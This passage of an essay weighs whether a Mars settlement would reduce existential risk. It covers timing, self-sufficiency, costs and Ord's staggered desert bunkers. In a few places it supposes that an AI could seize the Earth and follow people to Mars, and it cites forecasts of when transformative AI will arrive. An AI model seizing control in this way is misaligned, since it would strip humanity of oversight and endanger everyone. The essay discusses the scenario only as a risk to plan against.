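The astronomer Milan Ćirković also thinks the fear of war is exaggerated, at least within the solar system. In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), he responds to the philosopher Émile Torres, who had predicted that humanity's descendants would split into many species and live in constant fear of one another. Ćirković argues that Torres confuses settling Mars with settling the far side of the galaxy. Messages within the solar system take minutes or hours, a trivial delay compared with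 those in ancient empires, and he sees no reason to expect a Martian colony to bring more deadly conflict than people would face on Earth anyway.

Rendall expects peace because the planets would be too far apart to have much to do with each other, while Ćirković thinks Mars is close enough for the usual ties to hold. If Ćirković is right, Mars is also close enough to share many of Earth's other troubles.

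Even a small new risk of war could cancel the benefit of a second planet. If AI were the only other shared danger, settlement would still reduce the total risk unless, over the hundred years, it added more than about an 8 per cent chance of a war that destroyed both worlds. If all the large human-made risks were shared, an added chance of about one in 300 would be enough to make humanity less safe than on Earth alone.

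## Whether a settlement could come in time, and whether refuges on Earth are better

The calculations so far have assumed that a self-sustaining settlement already exists. None does, and sceptics argue that by the time one is ready, it will have little left to insure against. Their argument has three premises:

- Much of this century's existential risk comes from technologies that will arrive within a few decades.
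- A settlement provides no insurance until it is self-sustaining.
- Making a settlement self-sustaining will take many decades, perhaps more than a century.

If all of these are true, most of the danger will have struck or passed before the settlement can help.

Ord accepts the premise about technology. He told Wiblin in 2017 that some of the risky technologies were "coming up very soon, where we clearly do not have our act together". He also hoped that humanity would reach a safe position this century, so that it would be better prepared for dangers nobody has yet imagined. Musk himself accepts the premise about self-sufficiency.

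Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, commented on Lankhof's essay that self-sustaining, commercially viable colonies were unlikely within 60 years unless something like superhuman AI or nanotechnology came first. He stressed that he hadn't thought much about the subject. Ord does not make this argument about timing in *The Precipice*, though he would probably accept much of it.

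### The date for AI

In July 2026, Ord told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for transformative AI was 2038. By transformative AI he means systems that are capable of taking over the world and that at least double the pace of scientific and technological progress. He calls its arrival "the deadline for alignment", meaning that people must know how to make such systems safe by then.

Ord is very unsure when transformative AI will arrive. He could not rule out that it would come within nine months, or even that a company had already built it in secret, though he thought both unlikely. He also warned against using this uncertainty as an excuse to pick whichever date is most convenient.

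The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects powerful AI much sooner. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and a colleague's forecast moved by a similar amount. This milestone is less demanding than Ord's transformative AI, but no plan for Mars would produce a self-sustaining settlement by 2028.

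Musk hopes for a self-growing city on the Moon in less than ten years, which would be about two years before Ord's median. But he hopes to move at most tens of thousands of people there in that time, far short of the million he thinks self-sufficiency requires. In 2016, he estimated that a Mars settlement would become self-sustaining 40 to 100 years after the first ship. If the first ship lands in 2031 or 2032, as he now hopes, that would be between about 2071 and 2132.

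### What self-sufficiency would take

Estimates of the minimum population for a settlement range from about a hundred people to a million, largely because they measure different things. Gottlieb (2022), in *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation*, mentions an estimate of 110 settlers, whose author admits that infertility, inbreeding or a bad accident could destroy a group that small. In an earlier paper, *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, Gottlieb used the astronomer Chris Impey's figure of 5,000 as the minimum for a population to last. But he thinks a useful backup must also withstand heavy damage to its people and machinery, and he suggests a million people for that.

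Citing a study by Cannon and Britt, Gottlieb says a Martian colony would need at least a hundred years before it could grow all the food for a million people. The colonists would eat plants, insects and food grown from cell cultures. The farms would fill nine thousand miles of tunnels, each twelve feet wide, stacked underground and lit mainly by LEDs. Greenhouses on the surface would work badly, because walls strong enough for the thin, cold Martian air would block much of the sunlight.

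Aiming for half as many people might not save much time. Gottlieb suggests that most of the work could be building the first farms, power stations and factories, so settling the first 500,000 people would take far longer than settling the next 500,000.

Besides supplying food, a sealed settlement must recycle its air and water for decades. The best-known attempt at such recycling on Earth began in 1991, when eight people sealed themselves into Biosphere 2, a giant greenhouse in the Arizona desert, for two years. The oxygen level fell so far that the managers had to pump more in. Martian settlers could make oxygen from the carbon dioxide around them, but they would need machines to do it and factories to replace the machines.

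They would also need children, and nobody knows whether people can reliably have healthy ones in Mars's gravity, which is 38 per cent of Earth's. The cartoonist Zach Weinersmith, who went from enthusiast to sceptic while researching a book on space settlement, discussed the question with 80,000 Hours. Gottlieb proposed in his earlier paper that people could have children in spinning centres orbiting Mars, which would provide full Earth gravity.

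The hundred-year figure is much less certain than the precise tunnel length makes it look. Gottlieb had written in the earlier paper that a self-sufficient colony would "likely" take decades. But he gives a hundred years as a lower bound for food alone, so adding the other requirements is more likely to lengthen the estimate than shorten it.

### What a late start costs

Ord's estimates cover roughly the hundred years from 2020. A settlement that became self-sustaining in 2126 would therefore not reduce the one-in-six risk in his table. An earlier settlement would reduce that risk by an amount that depends on how much of the danger had already passed.

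The table below repeats the earlier calculation for the case where AI is the only danger that would reach both planets, but allows for a delay in establishing the settlement.

| Share of the non-AI risk that falls before the settlement is ready | Total chance of catastrophe | Reduction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 7.1 |
| One quarter | 12.4% | 5.4 |
| One half | 14.2% | 3.6 |
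| Three quarters | 16.0% | 1.8 |
| Nine tenths | 17.1% | 0.7 |
| All of it | 17.8% | 0 |

The benefit of a settlement shrinks almost in proportion to the share of the risk that comes before it is ready. If the risk were spread evenly over the century, a settlement ready in 2071 would lose about half its value. If most of the risk comes in the next few decades, as Ord's remarks suggest, it would lose more.

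The date when AI arrives does not affect this table. If an AI that seized the Earth would also take Mars, a settlement would not help against it, however early it was ready. It is therefore a mistake to count AI against settlement twice, once because it would follow people to Mars and again because it would arrive before the settlement was ready. Whether a settlement comes too late matters for the disasters that distance could stop, such as some pandemics, and for any AI disaster that stayed on one planet.

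A settlement that came too late to help this century could also still be useful in the next. Ord expects the Precipice to last a few centuries at most, and an engineered disease could be as deadly in 2150 as in 2050. The timing argument is therefore a reason not to rely on Mars for safety this century, but little reason to think Mars would never help.

AI might also speed up the building, though only after the AI itself had arrived. Suppose that a settlement needs another hundred years of work at today's pace, and that AI doubles the pace from 2038. The remaining 88 years of work would then take 44, and the settlement would be ready in 2082 instead of 2126. This is probably too simple, since children would still take about twenty years to grow up and ships could still leave for Mars only every 26 months. Ord also told Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might start out like a brilliant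 graduate and need six months to twenty years to become good at senior jobs.

Ord would like governments to agree on a moratorium on superintelligence. If they did, and it held, there would be more time to establish a settlement. Meanwhile, engineered disease would probably make up a larger share of the remaining risk, and distance offers some protection against it.

### Ord's desert shelter

In the 2017 interview, Ord objected to a Mars colony in the short term mainly because it was poor value for money. He told Wiblin that a refuge in a desert on Earth, with a shielded atmosphere, compared very favourably with it.

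He imagined two bunkers, each housing a crew for two years at a time, with their shifts staggered by a year. If, for example, a new crew goes into one of the bunkers each January, there is always a crew that has been sealed in for at least a year. If a virus spread for eleven months before anyone noticed it, that crew would have gone in before it began to circulate, and could stay inside until it was safe to come out.

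More bunkers would lengthen the protection. With four bunkers, and a new crew entering one of them every six months, some people would always have been isolated for at least eighteen months, although nobody would serve longer than two years.

Setting up a shelter on Earth is much easier than settling Mars because the shelter can rely on stored food and spare parts instead of farms and factories. It needs clean air and enough supplies to outlast the disaster. Its crew would then come out to breathable air, farmland and whatever tools remained.

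Slate Star Codex's *[ACC] Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (2019) treats space colonies and closed systems on Earth as two ways to keep a few thousand people alive in a self-sufficient bubble after every effort to protect the rest of civilisation has failed. Such a bubble is more ambitious than Ord's bunkers and would cost more.

Nobody has a reliable price for such a refuge. Its advocates give a very wide range because they haven't settled basic design questions. A site near a hydroelectric dam would be cheaper than one that needs its own small nuclear reactor. Guarding the air intakes against attackers could be extremely expensive, and the crew would have to do every repair from the inside, including changing the filters.

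A colony would probably cost far more than refuges on Earth. Gottlieb puts the price of reaching low Earth orbit on SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket at $2,720 per kilogram in 2018. At that price, lifting one tonne of cargo into orbit for each of a million settlers would cost about $2.7 trillion, not including the trip to Mars. At the $10 per kilogram that SpaceX hopes to reach with Starship, it would cost $10 billion. Launch would then no longer be the main obstacle, but building the colony's tunnels would still add to the cost.

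Gottlieb cites these falling prices in reply to Baum and colleagues, who thought refuges in space were unlikely to be worthwhile if the only goal was to reduce the risk of global catastrophe. He adds that refuges on Earth would not protect against a massive asteroid, and doubts that they would protect against any threat better than a colony would. But Ord puts the asteroid risk at about one in a million over the century, so by his estimate protection against asteroids would reduce existential risk very little.

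In a thread quoted in *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony would be a useful way*, on the website Arbital, Robert Wiblin said that people could get something similarly valuable on Earth for a fraction of the price. To make the comparison fairer, Paul Crowley suggested comparing a colony with a system of shelters that had the same budget. In *A permanent, self-sustaining off-Earth colony would be a much more effective mitigation*, also on Arbital, Rogstad (2016) says he thinks people fail to grasp how much that budget could buy. In his view, it could probably pay for equally large self-sustaining colonies underground in several climate zones, and more under the sea, all better protected than the one in space. He concedes that the costs are almost impossible to estimate, because nobody knows how large or complex the space colony would have to be.

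### Leaks, boredom and money

In a comment on Lankhof's essay, Greenblatt guessed that very good shelters would be "wildly cheaper and easier" than settlements and would offer most of the same benefits. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that people on Earth are bad at keeping isolated places isolated. Even if a government spent a fortune on a network of bunkers, one resident could break the quarantine by ordering a pizza or leaving a vent open. In the commenter's view, distance would keep settlers on Mars isolated. They would also learn quickly, because a serious mistake with the air supply would soon kill people, whereas a fault in a bunker might go unnoticed until the catastrophe.

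This is a good objection to a bunker that stands empty until an emergency. Ord's bunkers would always be occupied, and the occupants would discover most of the broken pumps and bad filters. If someone opened a door while no dangerous disease was circulating, the crew would only have to restart its months of isolation. A leak during a pandemic could kill everyone in one bunker, which is a reason to build several.

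Isolation is also hard on people. *The bunker project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if groups live in bunkers for years, social strife is the most likely cause of failure. It adds that survivors who repopulated the world would pass on whatever culture they had developed in the bunker. The Biosphere 2 crew split into two factions during its two years inside. But Ord's crews could go home after each shift, unlike most settlers on Mars.

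Lankhof granted that resilient shelters might bring similar benefits, but thought they lacked the incentives and excitement of settling space. He knew of no shelter built specifically to save humanity. The nearest examples he could think of were the Svalbard seed vault in the Arctic, some military bunkers and perhaps nuclear submarines. Greenblatt replied that people concerned about existential risk might have found better uses for their money.

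Lankhof's point matters because excitement attracts money that nobody would otherwise spend on safety. The commenter who favoured settlement expected trade to bring in such money too. Settlers might do research, design websites or make art for customers on Earth, and spend much of what they earned on staying alive. If private investors pay for most of a colony, it could be good value for everyone else even if it costs far more than a bunker.

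But excitement may fade before the colony is self-sustaining. Gottlieb gives the example of mining the Moon for helium-3, a possible fuel for nuclear fusion. Mining would require a small outpost at most, and a mining company would have little reason to turn that into a city that could survive without Earth.

Refuges on Earth and settlements in space could also help each other. A contributor to the discussion of *Help us make civilizational refuges happen* points out that high-quality refuges could use technology developed for space habitats, and that a company that learns to dig tunnels cheaply on Earth could dig airtight ones on Mars.

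### Half a settlement, and an early start

The same commenter under Lankhof's essay also disputed the premise that a settlement is useless until it is fully self-sustaining. If a pandemic killed everyone on Earth, a colony that still depended on imported parts could repopulate the planet, provided its stores outlasted the disaster and it had ships for a couple of trips back. The commenter thought a colony might provide a meaningful backup of this kind by 2050 to 2060, with about two-thirds of Ord's hundred years left.

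This is probably the best answer to the timing argument. The colony would need working ships, fuel for the return trip, and enough people to start again. The Earth would also have to be fit to live on when they arrived, and a crew in the desert could survive most disasters that left it that way. Shelters could be ready sooner, so the half-finished colony would mainly be a backup in case the shelters failed.

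The commenter also suspected that longtermists expected AI too soon, partly because of groupthink, and suggested that it might cause a disaster on the scale of losing the internet rather than extinction. At the time, Greenblatt himself thought there was more than a 25 per cent chance that AI would take longer than 30 years. The AI Futures Project's forecasts have since moved toward earlier dates.

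The National Space Society, an American group that promotes settlement, published *Critique of A City on Mars* in reply to the book Weinersmith wrote with his wife Kelly. The critique argues that if settlement is a century away, people need to push as hard as possible now, because technologies do not develop by themselves. It compares waiting to having fifty years to deal with climate change and doing nothing for forty of them in the hope of better machines.

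Gottlieb makes a similar point by comparing a colony to health insurance, which nobody should put off buying until they are dying. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth, it would be too late to begin a colony. However, health insurance usually starts soon after the first payment, whereas a colony might not provide protection for a hundred years. The same money could pay for shelters, vaccines or work on AI safety, which might help much sooner.

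In his later paper, Gottlieb doubts that democracies will start a colony early. In one telephone survey, people valued saving one life now as much as saving 45 lives in a hundred years. When the question was worded differently, the ratio fell to about three to one. Even so, voters might prefer to leave an expensive colony to the next generation, which would have the same reason to leave it to the one after. Gottlieb fears that the colonies most likely to be built despite this impatience are also those where colonists might suffer most.
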